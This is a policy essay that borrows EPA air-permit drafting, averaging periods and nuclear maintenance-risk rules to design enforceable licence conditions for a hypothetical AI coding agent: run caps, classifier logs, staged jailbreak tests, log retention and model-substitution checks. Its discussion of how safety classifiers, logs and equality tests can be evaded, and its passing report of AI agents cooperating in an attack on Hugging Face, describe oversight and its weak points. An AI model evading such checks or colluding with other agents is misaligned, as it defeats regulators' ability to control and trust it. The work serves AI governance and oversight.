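Hunt and Seitz's rule on pollution controls is probably the most useful for AI. A permit may assume that a filter or an incinerator removes 99 percent of a pollutant, but an inspector cannot see the removal rate. They therefore tell officials to write into the permit the operating parameters and assumptions they relied on when they accepted the figure. For an incinerator, one such parameter is temperature, which anyone can read from a gauge. In their example, a permit that requires a fabric filter with 99 percent efficiency but includes no such parameters isn't enforceable in practice, unless the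 company must instead continuously monitor how opaque the smoke is.

Hunt and Seitz allow two exceptions in which an emission limit can do the work of an operating limit.

- Sometimes officials cannot find workable parameters for the control equipment. They may then use a short-term emission limit, such as pounds per hour, if it reflects the operation of that equipment. The company must install and run a continuous emission monitor and keep the data, and the permit must specify that officials may use the data to determine compliance.
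- Some coating businesses use so many different paints, so unpredictably, that a cap on gallons would be unworkable. They may have an emission limit if they calculate emissions every day from the quantity and solvent content of each coating used.

Even a coating business usually needs a cap on the gallons of coating it uses. In the guidance's example, the business can use 15,000 gallons a month at 3 pounds of volatile compounds per gallon, so it could emit 270 tons a year. A cap of 13,500 gallons a month lowers that to 243 tons. An inspector can check compliance with the cap using paint invoices.

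The exception for continuous monitoring depends on honest monitoring. In 1995 a federal court in Colorado considered an indictment alleging that the plywood manufacturer Louisiana-Pacific, again the defendant, had tampered with the smoke monitors required by a 1988 state permit and falsified their reports. The court held that the indictment charged federal crimes, according to ELR's *United States v. Louisiana Pac. Corp* (1995).

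### Whether the 1989 guidance still stands

The guidance was never a regulation, and EPA has left its current status a little unclear. EPA's *Limiting Potential to Emit (PTE) & Synthetic Minor Sources*, an index last updated in March 2026, still lists it, but according to a disclaimer on the same page, a listing does not show that a document reflects EPA's current views or has any legal effect. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) covers many recent changes to this permit programme, up to a rule that EPA published on 25 September, and does not mention a withdrawal of the guidance.

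The guidance is out of date in requiring that the federal government be able to enforce a limit. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 1995, in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*. Limits that a state can enforce may now also count, but they still have to be enforceable in practice.

Good drafting rules don't ensure good permits. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021), the agency's internal watchdog, recommended that EPA update its guidance on practical enforceability and create a plan to oversee synthetic minor permits. The review also covered whether control devices were achieving the reductions that permits assumed, according to Mitchell Williams' *EPA Oversight of Synthetic Minor Source Permitting*, a law firm's summary. In 2024 the Office reported that EPA had not ensured that two large agencies, in Texas and southern California, identified a particular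 group of these plants, and gave reliance on unenforceable guidance as one cause. An AI regulator that wants its drafting rules followed should probably put them in a regulation.

### Conditions for an AI agent

No frontier AI licence has been drafted like an air permit, so this is only an analogy. Air permit officials assume the maximum for whatever a permit leaves open, and an AI regulator could start by doing the same with a safety case. Suppose the coding agent's developer has enough servers for a million runs a day. If the licence doesn't cap runs, the regulator would use that figure instead of the forecast 100,000, and the expected number of attempts that get past the safeguards would rise from 0.37 to 3.65 a year. If the licence doesn't require the classifier either, the number would be 365. The developer can get back to 0.37 only by accepting a cap and a duty to keep the classifier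 running. This gives it a reason to ask for clear conditions, as factories do.

A condition is easier to enforce when a single log entry can show a breach. "No internet access" and "classifier on for all traffic" are conditions of this kind, and they resemble limits on operating hours or fuel. "The agent must not cause serious harm" is more like a blanket limit on emissions. To prove a breach, an inspector would have to learn of the harm, trace it to a particular run and show that it counts as "serious".

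Regulators have a further reason to prefer operating limits for AI, because the outcomes in a safety case are so rare, whereas a chimney emits something every hour. Even if attempts got past the coding agent's safeguards three times as often as its safety case assumes, which would invalidate the claim, 33 percent of years would pass without a successful attempt. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a year without one.

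The analogy fails in some places. Machinery limits what a factory can make, but a developer can rent more servers, so "maximum capacity" is partly a matter of choice. The regulator would have to pick a measure, such as all the computing the developer has under contract. A plant running as designed also releases roughly the same vapours for each ton of waferboard, whereas an agent's failure rate can change overnight if somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Records are better for software, though, because the developer's systems can log a number, a time and a token count for every run, and the developer needs much of this for billing anyway.

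The table applies EPA's method to a version of the coding agent that runs code and also browses the web. The numbers are illustrative. They come from the running example or are invented, and are not suitable for a real licence.

| Assumption | Quantity | Limit | Record | Proof of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use stays at the level assessed | Runs started, including retries and copies the agent starts itself | 100,000 in a calendar day | Run log, checked against customer bills | A day with more than 100,000 run numbers |
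| Users are identified employees of business customers | Runs from accounts without a completed identity check | None | Account register, matched to the run log | One run from such an account |
| Code runs without internet access, and browsing uses a separate read-only browser | Connections from the code environment to addresses outside an approved list | None | Log of the network gateway | One completed connection |
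| No run gets more computing than the tests allowed | Tokens read and written per run | 10 million | Token meter, checked against computing invoices | One run above 10 million |
| The tested classifier screens all traffic | Model calls without a decision from the approved classifier version | None | Classifier log, matched to the log of model calls | One call with no decision, or with another version number |
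| Staff respond quickly to alerts | Minutes from an alert until the run stops or a named person clears it | 30 | Times of alerts, clearances and stopped runs | One run still active, and not cleared, after 30 minutes |

Every row is a separate condition, as Hunt and Seitz recommend. If the rows were combined into "100,000 screened runs a day of up to 10 million tokens each", a developer could argue that an unscreened run, or one of 11 million tokens, doesn't count towards the 100,000.

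The definitions need as much care as the numbers. An agent that splits a task among twenty copies of itself could count as one run or as twenty-one, and the licence should count it the way the developer did in its tests. "Internet access" also needs a clear definition. A program that only looks up the address of a website still exchanges data with an outside server, and many companies let code download software packages through an internal copy of a public library, so the third row refers to connections outside an approved list. It helps to count at a point that all traffic must pass through. In the Louisiana-Pacific judgment, a cap on one machine in the production line effectively capped the whole plant.

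Where possible, the table pairs a log with a record that somebody keeps for another purpose. The judge in Louisiana-Pacific listed accounting and purchasing records, which are the same sort of evidence. A developer that wanted to hide a million runs would have to alter its run log, its customers' bills and its computing invoices, and other firms hold some of those records.

The classifier row still leaves a gap, because it shows that the classifier was on and not that it worked. The safety case needs a 99 percent catch rate, and an inspector cannot check that on live traffic, since nobody knows how many attempts the classifier missed. This is the same problem as the fabric filter. The licence could list the parameters behind the 99 percent, such as the classifier's version, the score at which it blocks a request, the languages it covers and what happens if it fails to answer in time. (If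 the system lets traffic through whenever the classifier is slow, "on" means rather little.)

The regulator could add a test in which an inspector sends the classifier 500 staged attempts and the licence requires it to stop at least 491. A classifier that catches exactly 99 percent would miss five on average and fail about 3 percent of the time, while one that catches 97 percent would miss 15 on average and fail about 93 percent of the time. Failing the test would breach the licence, so nobody would have to argue about the true catch rate. The inspector would need new attempts each time, because the developer could train the classifier on the old ones.

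### Harm within the limits

Harm can still occur when a company obeys all of its operating limits. Louisiana-Pacific's heater gave off far more carbon monoxide when the fire smouldered, and a cap on tons of waferboard would not have prevented that. Likewise, the coding agent could make 90,000 runs a day, with every call screened and every alert answered, and still do more damage than the safety case predicted if criminals found a request that the classifier doesn't recognise.

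EPA's guidance calls for an operating limit in addition to an emission limit because an emission limit alone is hard to enforce. The operating limit depends entirely on the assessment behind it, which multiplies hours of operation by pounds emitted per hour. An inspector can check the hours every week, but only the emission limit covers an error in the pounds-per-hour figure.

An AI licence could pair them too, preferably with an outcome that happens often enough to count. In the coding agent's safety case, the classifier blocks about 36 attempts a year, or three a month. The licence could require the developer to report and investigate any month with eight or more. If the assumed rate is right and attempts are independent, such a month would occur by chance about once in seven years. If attempts became three times as common, the count would reach eight in the first month about two times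 in three, and within two months about nine times in ten. This count includes only the attempts the classifier caught, so the licence would need the staged tests as well. The requirement also gives the developer a small incentive to classify a blocked attempt as something else.

EPA's exception for continuous monitoring may be a better model for outcomes that the developer can record directly, such as the number of emails an agent sends to strangers. The licence could then limit the outcome itself, provided it also requires the developer to run the monitor, keep the data and accept the data as evidence against it. Without that last requirement, a dispute about a breach could become a dispute about whether the data proves anything.

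A regulator may also lack the legal power to impose outcome conditions. In *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered a water permit for a sewage plant that discharges into the Pacific. Besides many specific requirements, the permit prohibited discharges that contributed to a violation of water quality standards in the ocean. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Clean Water Act does not allow such "end-result" requirements. EPA has to work out what a discharger must do to protect the water and put that in the permit.

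The majority relied partly on fairness. Under the Act, a discharger that complies with its permit generally complies with the law, and that protection would be worth little if the city could follow every specific rule and still face penalties because the ocean was too dirty. The majority also pointed out that several dischargers may use the same water, and the Act gives no method for dividing the blame among them. The four dissenters on this point, led by Justice Barrett, thought the Act's wording was broad enough to cover the condition. It authorises "any more stringent limitation" necessary to meet the standards, and they considered an instruction not to violate the standards to be a limitation.

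The decision rests on the wording of one statute, so it doesn't settle what an AI regulator could do under another. It also leaves in place ordinary limits on what a discharger releases, including some that are not numerical. The distinction between what a discharger releases and the resulting state of the ocean is still helpful for AI. A limit on how often an agent tries to break into computers is like a discharge limit, because it covers only what the developer's own system does. A condition that the agent must not contribute to a rise in cybercrime is like a condition on the state of the ocean, and it would raise the same question of how to divide the blame when criminals use several companies' models. "Must not cause serious harm" lies somewhere between the two. A legislature that wants its regulator to use conditions on outcomes would be wise to authorise them expressly in the statute.

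## Over what period should use be counted?

The illustrative licence for the coding agent counts runs by the calendar day, because a yearly total would let the developer fit a year's runs into a few days. The day is the licence's averaging period, the time over which a regulator totals or averages a quantity before comparing it with a limit.

A regulator has two reasons to count use over a short period. It shouldn't have to wait a year to prove a breach, and some harm depends on how much use happens at once. These problems need different solutions. A limit on use over the previous twelve months, checked every day, lets the regulator act quickly, but the developer can still use its whole allowance in a fortnight.

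### How long a regulator has to wait

American air regulators were mostly concerned about delay. EPA's *Time Frames for Determination of Applicability to New Source Review* (1986) reports that staff from the agency's headquarters and all ten regional offices met in Denver in January 1986. They agreed that EPA should generally not accept a cap on a plant's hours, fuel or materials if use was counted over more than a month. Under the Clean Air Act at the time, EPA had to send a notice of violation first, and could take formal action only if the violation continued for more than 30 days. With a yearly cap, officials might have had no violation to report until December. The company could then have argued that the violation ended on 1 January, when the count reset.

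The same delay would affect an AI licence. Suppose the coding agent's developer runs 200,000 tasks a day from 1 January, twice the assessed rate. It breaks a daily cap of 100,000 at about noon on the first day and a monthly cap of 3 million in the middle of January. It doesn't break a yearly cap of 36.5 million until early July.

Companies that could not work within a monthly cap, for example because their production was seasonal, could have a rolling limit instead. EPA defined this as a limit on the total over the most recent period, rechecked at short intervals. If a permit limits the total for any 365 consecutive days, officials can check it every day. The longest version EPA would accept was a twelve-month total checked once a month.

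Some people soon tried to apply this policy to emissions. In April 1987 Rothblatt, of EPA's Chicago regional office, wrote that 3M had not shown why a daily emission limit was impossible for a pilot coating machine. Two days later, in *Clarification of New Source Review Policy on Averaging Times for Production Limitations*, Seitz (1987) complained of several attempts to misuse the 1986 policy. He wrote that production limits could generally cover one month at most, but an emission limit had to be short-term and specific enough for EPA to determine compliance at any time. Neither a cap in tons per year nor a rolling yearly average was enough by itself.

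The distinction applies to AI because a licence may include a test of results as well as a count of runs. In the earlier example, an inspector sends the classifier 500 staged attempts, and it may miss at most nine. Suppose the inspector does this every quarter and the classifier misses 2, 2, 2 and then 30. The average is nine, so a classifier that missed 6 percent of attempts in the last quarter would still meet a limit applied to the yearly average. The licence should require the classifier to pass each quarterly test.

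The 1989 guidance by Hunt and Seitz kept the one-month rule and added that a production or operating limit for a calendar year could never reduce a plant's potential to emit. In one of their examples, a boiler's permit fails because it allows 8,000 hours a year, but would pass if it allowed 666 hours a month. The monthly limit is less convenient for the company because it would have to stop the boiler for 78 hours in every 31-day month, instead of taking the year's 760 idle hours in one summer shutdown.

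Hunt and Seitz therefore still allowed rolling limits as an exception, mainly for plants with "substantial and unpredictable annual variation in production", such as emergency boilers. If the variation is seasonal, officials should first try setting a different limit for each month. A pulp drier that closes from December to April could have a limit of zero hours for those months.

*Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit* (Rasnic, 1992) later answered a regional office's questions about nine kinds of business. An emergency standby unit was the classic case for a long rolling limit. A printer of Christmas cards generally did not justify one, because its rush is predictable and officials could set higher limits for the busy months and lower ones for the rest of the year. The company had to prove that it needed the flexibility, usually from its own history.

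By this reasoning, most AI developers would not qualify for a long rolling limit. A coding agent is busier on weekdays, so a licence can set a higher cap for those days. A product launch is predictable, like the Christmas rush, and the developer also chooses its date. A service that answers questions during floods or epidemics has a better case for a long limit, because nobody knows in advance when those will happen.

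A new system has no past year of use to count. If it runs at twice the permitted rate from the start, it will take six months to exceed a rolling yearly limit. Rasnic suggested that officials decide case by case on interim limits for the first year. Some companies had offered to start with data from the year before. An AI developer could do that if a new version replaced an old one with similar use, but an entirely new product would need the interim limits.

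### The turn of the year

A calendar-year cap of N runs permits nearly 2N in a few weeks. The developer could save its allowance until late December, use it all before the year ends, and immediately start on the next year's allowance. If the coding agent's developer can run 3 million tasks a day, it can complete 73 million in about 24 days without breaking a cap of 36.5 million a year. Shorter fixed periods have the same flaw but allow far fewer extra runs.

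| Limit | Largest burst it permits at 3 million runs a day | Length of the burst |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5 million in a calendar year | 73 million | 24 days |
| 36.5 million in any twelve calendar months | 36.5 million | 12 days |
| 3 million in a calendar month | 6 million | 2 days |
| 100,000 in a calendar day | 200,000 | 96 minutes |

The rolling limit in the second row prevents the doubling at New Year, but because it counts whole months, it still allows nearly 73 million runs within 365 days. A developer could use one full allowance at the end of January and another at the start of the following January, only eleven months later. Checking the total for the last 365 days every day would prevent this. The check adds very little work for a company that already logs every run, although it would have been tedious for a factory in 1986.

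A rolling yearly limit permits 36.5 million runs in twelve days, however often the regulator tests it. Whether that matters depends on how the harm arises.

### When a peak does more harm than an average

The regulation of toxic pollution shows why the counting period should match the time over which exposure causes harm. American regulators treat the risk from a carcinogen in water as proportional to the lifetime dose, so they average its concentration over 70 years. A fish may die within hours, so EPA (1994) describes separate criteria for short-term and long-term harm to aquatic life. It derives the short-term criterion from tests lasting 48 to 96 hours.

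For some AI failures, every run has the same small, independent chance of causing an accident. A million runs then cause the same expected number of accidents whether they take a day or a year. A yearly cap is enough to limit that number, and a shorter period only helps the regulator enforce the cap.

When a flaw affects every copy, however, the damage depends on the rate of use while the flaw lasts. Suppose an update disables the coding agent's classifier and staff notice after six hours. At the assessed rate of 100,000 runs a day, about 25,000 runs go unscreened. At 3 million a day, 750,000 do, though the yearly total may be the same in both cases.

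Bursts of use can also overwhelm the staff who review flagged runs. In a hypothetical case, a licence caps an agent at 1 million runs a year, a safeguard flags 1 percent of runs for human review, and the staff can review 30 a day. If use is even, there are about 2,740 runs a day and 27 are flagged, so the staff can keep up. But if customers make 100,000 runs in three days, perhaps because a competitor's service has failed, about 1,000 runs are flagged and the staff can review only 90 of them in that time.

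1. The burst produces 1,000 flags. The staff read 90 of them during the three days, which leaves 910.
2. The other 900,000 runs, spread evenly over the remaining 362 days, produce about 24.9 new flags a day.
3. The staff can read 30, so they clear the backlog at about 5.1 flags a day. This takes roughly 177 days.

The developer never exceeds its yearly cap. If staff read the flags in order of arrival, a flag that arrives just after the burst waits about 30 days, and delays continue for almost six months. If they read the newest first, some flags from the burst stay unread for months. Sorting by severity helps if the software can tell which flags are serious. A safety case that assumes somebody reads every flag within a day is wrong for nearly half the year.

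A cap of 3,000 runs a day would have prevented most of this, since it permits about 30 flags. But with an average of 30 flags a day, the number would exceed 30 on about 45 percent of days even if flags arrived independently, and a backlog would slowly build up. The regulator should set the daily cap somewhat lower or require more reviewers. It could also require that no flag wait more than 24 hours. The developer could then accept a rush of customers if it had enough staff, but a breach would become apparent only after flags had started to wait.

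### Converting a limit from one period to another

A regulator may know how much use is safe in one day but need a limit for the month. American water regulators have the same problem with toxic discharges, and since 1991 the EPA has recommended a statistical method for solving it. Regulators first work out the long-term average at which a plant would rarely exceed the safe daily level, then use that figure to calculate a daily maximum and a monthly average.

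The method assumes that daily discharges follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Most days are near or below the average and a few are far above it. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures the spread, and is the standard deviation divided by the average. With σ² = ln(1 + CV²), the formulas are:

- Long-term average = safe daily level × exp(0.5σ² − zσ)
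- Daily maximum = long-term average × exp(zσ − 0.5σ²)
- Monthly average limit = long-term average × exp(zσₙ − 0.5σₙ²), where σₙ² = ln(1 + CV²/n) and n is the number of samples a month

The value of z determines how rarely a well-run plant should exceed the limit by chance. EPA recommends the 99th percentile (z = 2.326) for the first two formulas and the 95th (z = 1.645) for the monthly limit. If officials have no better data, they use a CV of 0.6. The daily maximum is then 3.11 times the long-term average, and the monthly limit, based on four samples, is 1.55 times that average.

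Suppose the coding agent's staff can safely supervise 100,000 runs in a day and daily use has a CV of 0.6. The daily maximum is then still 100,000 runs, but the monthly average may not exceed about 50,000 a day, and the long-term average must be about 32,000 a day. At that long-term average, the developer makes 11.7 million runs a year, about a third of the 36.5 million it would get by multiplying the daily maximum by 365. If use were more erratic, with a CV of 2, the long-term average would have to fall below 12,000 a day.

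EPA also warns against using a safe level for a short period as the limit for a longer one. If a river can tolerate a certain average over four days, a monthly limit with the same number lets a plant exceed that average for four days and make up for it by discharging less later. A licence would repeat this mistake if it turned "100,000 runs a day" into "an average of 100,000 runs a day over the month".

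Daily AI use may not follow a lognormal distribution. It rises and falls with the working week. A popular product may double its use within months, making last year's average out of date. One customer's faulty script could send more requests in an hour than everyone else sends in a day. A cap on available computing, on the other hand, cuts off the largest peaks.

The monthly formula also treats the samples as independent. A developer that logs every day has about 30 samples, which lowers the multiplier from 1.55 to 1.19. But busy days tend to cluster, because a new feature or a competitor's outage increases use for a week or more. The average of 30 daily samples therefore varies more than the formula predicts. A regulator would do better to take the 99th percentile from the developer's daily logs and check separately how the service behaved in its busiest weeks.

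A more basic difference is that a treatment plant can't choose exactly how much copper leaves its pipe on a given day, so its limits have to allow for chance. A developer can refuse or delay the 100,001st run, so the regulator can set a hard cap on runs at the safe level and let the developer decide how close to it to operate. The statistical method is more useful for quantities the developer can't control directly, such as the number of alerts or blocked attempts.

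### Two limits on the same quantity

If both the total and the peak matter, a licence can limit both, as American radiation rules do for members of the public. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the external dose in any area open to the public may not exceed 0.002 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in any one hour, and a person's total dose from the licensed operation may not exceed 0.1 rem a year. With only the hourly limit, someone could receive 0.002 rem every hour, reaching 0.1 rem in 50 hours and about 17.5 rem in a year. With only the yearly limit, someone could receive the whole 0.1 rem in one hour.

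The rules also let a licence holder demonstrate compliance without tracking individual people. According to the eCFR, the licence holder can show, as part of the test, that a person who stood in the public area all the time would get no more than 0.002 rem in an hour and 0.05 rem in a year from external sources. An AI regulator could similarly assume that every customer's account runs at its maximum permitted rate all the time, rather than predict how each customer will behave, and check whether the safeguards would still be adequate.

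In the unread-flags example, the licence might cap use at 1 million runs a year and 2,800 a day. The daily cap keeps the expected number of flags at 28 or fewer a day, and the yearly cap limits the expected number of accidents. A three-day burst would then include at most 8,400 runs and about 84 flags. The daily cap alone would allow 1.02 million runs a year, so the yearly cap adds very little here. It would matter more for a developer with many reviewers but a high accident rate.

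### Short periods in a riskier configuration

So far the risk per run has stayed constant while the number of runs varied. Nuclear plants face the opposite case, in which the plant runs steadily but becomes more dangerous for a few days while workers repair a pump. Federal rules require operators to assess and manage the extra risk from maintenance. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association, describes the industry's method in its *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), which it has since revised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses the guideline with exceptions.

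The usual measure of risk at a nuclear plant is the chance of damage to the reactor core. At a hypothetical plant, that chance might normally be 1 in 100,000 a year but rise to 40 in 100,000 a year while a pump is out of service. If the repair takes three days, the added probability is (40 − 1)/100,000 × 3/365, or about 3 in a million. The average over the year rises only from 1 to about 1.3 in 100,000, so someone looking only at the yearly figure could easily miss that the risk was forty times its normal level for three days.

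Operators normally avoid choosing a configuration that adds a risk of more than 1 in 100,000, and they take extra precautions above 1 in a million. At the invented plant, the repair would reach 1 in a million after about a day and 1 in 100,000 after nine. American practice also discourages extreme configurations, however short, because almost any risk can look acceptable on average if it lasts a very short time.

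A plant's licence traditionally sets a fixed time for which each piece of equipment may be out of service. A draft NEI guideline, and later NEI's *Risk Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 4b* (2012), describe an alternative in which the operator calculates a "completion time" from the risk of the plant's actual configuration. Unlike a fixed time, the calculated time can allow for other equipment being broken at the same time, but it is harder to check because the inspector has to trust the operator's risk model.

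The coding agent's classifier is comparable to the pump. With the classifier off, every attempt gets through, which adds about 0.1 successful attempts a day at 100,000 runs a day. The safety case leaves a margin of 0.63 successful attempts a year, so just over six days without the classifier would use it up. At 3 million runs a day, the margin would last about five hours.

A licence could therefore allow a short outage if the developer reduces use meanwhile. But for most products it is simpler to stop the agent until the classifier works again. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, so an operator may have good reason to finish a repair with the plant running. Pausing a coding agent creates no comparable danger. Exceptions make more sense where people depend on the system, as in a hospital. The calculation also assumes that attempts arrive at the usual rate during the outage,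 which will be false if criminals notice it has started.

### Counts that already appear in law

Laws that already count AI users or automated vehicles use different periods. Under most of these counts, a company that passes the threshold takes on new duties but does not break a rule by doing so.

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets special duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. Companies must publish their user numbers at least every six months, averaged over the past six months. Once the European Commission designates a service, its duties include yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The Commission removes the designation only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

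A six-month average prevents a brief surge from triggering the duties, but it understates the current use of a growing service. If the number of users grows by 10 percent a month, the latest month is about 25 percent above the average, so a service whose average has just reached 45 million already has about 56 million users. ChatGPT's search feature grew faster than that. OpenAI reported that it had about 41 million average monthly users in the Union in the six months to March 2025, just below the 45 million threshold, and about 120 million in the six months to September 2025. That autumn, the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. One difficulty was that the figures covered only search, and ChatGPT does much else.

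China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services, such as artificial companions, also include triggers based on the number of users. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required a security assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Using both counts makes some sense, because registrations accumulate and show a service's reach even if most people have left, while monthly active users show how many people it affects now.

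User counts suit harms that spread from person to person, or duties that would be too heavy for a small firm, but they are a poor substitute for a usage rate. A person who asks one question in a month and a company account that starts 10,000 agent runs may each count as one user. If the coding agent's customers doubled their runs without hiring anyone, the user count would not change.

US federal law lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration exempt manufacturers from some safety standards, which matters for driverless vehicles that have no steering wheel or mirrors. At the start of 2026, the statute limited the main exemptions for new designs to 2,500 vehicles sold per manufacturer in any twelve-month period. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000, but it did not become law.

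"Any twelve-month period" makes this a rolling limit, so a manufacturer can't sell 2,500 vehicles in December and another 2,500 in January. But the cap counts sales, and vehicles stay on the road after the year ends. The exemption the agency granted in 2020 to Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles, allowed up to 5,000 over two years. The cap also doesn't limit how far each vehicle drives. A driverless taxi that covers 200 miles a day counts the same as a private car that covers 40, but has five times the exposure.

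The AI equivalent would be a cap on new customer accounts each year. It would slow the spread of an unfamiliar system and give the regulator valuable time to learn from the first customers. But it would not enforce the assumption of 100,000 coding agent runs a day, because accounts would accumulate and there would be no limit on how many tasks each could run.

### Copies running at once

For an agent that works for hours or days, the number of copies running at once may be a better measure than the number of runs. Under Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, the average number running equals the number started per day multiplied by the average length of a run in days. If the coding agent starts 100,000 runs a day, about 347 are active at a time on average when each lasts five minutes, and 700,000 when each lasts a week.

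That difference matters most when somebody has to supervise or stop the agents. A team that can watch 500 active runs could cope with the first case but not the second, even though the same number of runs start each day in both. If a shared flaw makes the agents misbehave, the damage before staff shut them down also depends on how many are active. Copies may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, and in that case a safety case's tests of a single agent provide little evidence about how a thousand would behave.

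A cap on active copies also stops a developer from saving up its allowance for a burst, because it applies at every moment. A cap of 347 limits total working time to about 8,300 agent-hours in any day and about 3 million in any year, whenever the year begins. An inspector can check compliance using only the start and finish times in the run log, from which a short program can calculate how many copies were active at each moment.

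The cap doesn't limit the number of runs, though. If each task takes ten seconds, 347 copies can complete 3 million a day. A developer whose safety case depends on how often users can try a new jailbreak would still need a cap on runs, since each run allows another attempt. The coding agent may face both short and long tasks, so its licence should probably include both caps.

The licence should also define "copy". One loaded model on a server can handle many conversations at once, so a count of loaded models would miss most of the activity. The licence should instead count active agent sessions, including any that an agent starts itself, and specify whether a session waiting for a customer's reply counts. If it excludes waiting sessions, a developer could have thousands of paused agents, and the count would jump within seconds of a common trigger, such as the end of an outage.

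## How can a regulator tell what is actually running?

The illustrative licence for the coding agent limits runs, accounts, connections, tokens and response times. Nearly all the proof of a breach comes from the developer's own systems, so a regulator needs to know whether those systems count everything they should and whether an outsider can check them.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, including token counts, account records, filters and rate limits. But only three of the twenty would show cryptographically which model produced an answer, and none of the four companies offers any of those three through its API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Ansari also found that the available methods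 work only if the deployer cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

| Quantity | Who holds the record | How an inspector can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | The developer, with copies in customers' bills | Plant test runs and look for them in the log | Internal use and downloaded models |
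| Users | The developer, or the cloud company that sells access | Match accounts to identity checks | Who is really using an account |
| Tools | The developer for its own tools, the deployer for any it adds | Read the deployer's network logs | What an added tool does when called |
| Model version | The developer | Statistical tests or a signed statement from the chip | Small changes, and servers outside the check |
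| Safeguards | The developer | Match the classifier log to model calls, and send staged attempts | Attacks unlike the staged ones |

### Records of use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return a token count with each response. Customers will complain if a bill is too high, but they cannot tell whether the developer leaves runs out of the log it gives the regulator. An inspector can test for this by buying runs through ordinary-looking accounts. If the log omits 2 percent of runs at random, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of 200 such runs will be missing. The inspector can also use these runs to check whether the log records the right model version, token count and classifier decision.

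Planted runs won't reveal internal use, because an inspector can't open a customer account for the developer's own research. The inspector would have to compare the computing power the developer owns or rents with the amount customers' runs use. That comparison will be rough, since Ansari found no company that meters energy use for each request.

Account records show who signed up, but they are weaker than a bank's identity checks and don't reliably show a user's nationality. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen logins from business customers. A thief using such a login would appear in the coding agent's records as an identified employee.

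Tool use is even harder to check. If the developer runs a tool itself, such as a web search, it can log what the tool did. If a customer adds a tool, the model only writes a request, and the customer's software carries it out and returns text. The developer can log the request and the returned text, but not what the tool did. OpenAI tells customers that remote MCP servers, which connect a model to outside tools, are third-party services with their own data retention rules. To check a condition on the coding agent's connections, a regulator would therefore need records from each customer's network.

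### Where the logs stop

Anthropic makes logging a condition of access to its most capable models. According to its *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days for every model on a short list, which includes Mythos 5, a model open only to approved partners. Automated systems review the data during that time. The company then deletes it automatically, unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep it. Anthropic says it keeps the data because some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

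The rule applies on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Eligible customers can temporarily use the listed Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic offers no such option for Mythos 5. The rule is company policy that Anthropic can change, though it resembles a licence condition on monitoring.

Keeping records for 30 days is long enough to spot many attacks but short for an inspection. An inspector who came every quarter would find content from only the last 30 days, and checking a rolling yearly cap takes a year of counts. A licence could set separate periods, perhaps two years for run numbers, times, versions and token counts, and 30 days for content. The counts take up little space and reveal much less about customers than the content does.

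OpenAI generally keeps its monitoring logs for up to 30 days, whereas Anthropic's retention figure is a minimum. Approved customers can have their content excluded from OpenAI's logs. OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information separately from content, so an inspector could probably still count these customers' runs, but could not read what the agent did in them.

When a developer sells through other companies' clouds, the record of use is split among several parties. Ansari found that a customer on Google's cloud can log requests to another company's model only through a regional connection, and that the log then belongs to the customer. Amazon warned in its announcement of Fable 5, quoted on the forum mirror Hacker Neus, that data would leave Amazon's security boundary once a customer accepted retention, which implies that it otherwise stayed inside. If the coding agent's developer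 sells through its own service and three clouds, each channel could stay below 100,000 runs a day while the total reached nearly 400,000. The licence would have to make one party responsible for adding up the runs across all channels.

Downloaded models send back no data on how they are used. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone with suitable hardware can run it offline, and further training can remove its safeguards. The developer may know how many people downloaded the model but not how often they use it. Under EPA's approach to air permits, a regulator would assume the maximum possible use, which has no obvious upper limit. A safety case could therefore hardly rely on limited usage. The developer would have to argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, whatever tools or training users add.

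### Testing which model answers

A company may not be running the model it claims to run. Most research on detecting this concerns fraud, in which a seller answers some requests with a cheaper model, but the same tests could help an inspector check whether a company is running the licensed version.

A regulator can't find out by asking the model, because the operator can instruct it to give any name. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical method called model equality testing.

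1. The auditor sends prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, and collects several answers from each.
2. The auditor compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is the average similarity within the service's answers, plus the average within the trusted copy's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups. It should be near zero if the model is the same.
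3. The auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates. If the real figure is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the service fails.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this test on compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20 percent of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed version. It worked better on larger ones, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, it detected about 5 percent of cases, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

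Other checks on text did little better. A classifier trained to tell compressed models from the originals was right about half the time, and benchmark scores were generally too close to separate them. A dishonest operator could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Exact comparison failed because it can reject a genuine model. With randomness in word choice switched off, none of 100 answers from commercial services exactly matched those from Cai and colleagues' own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

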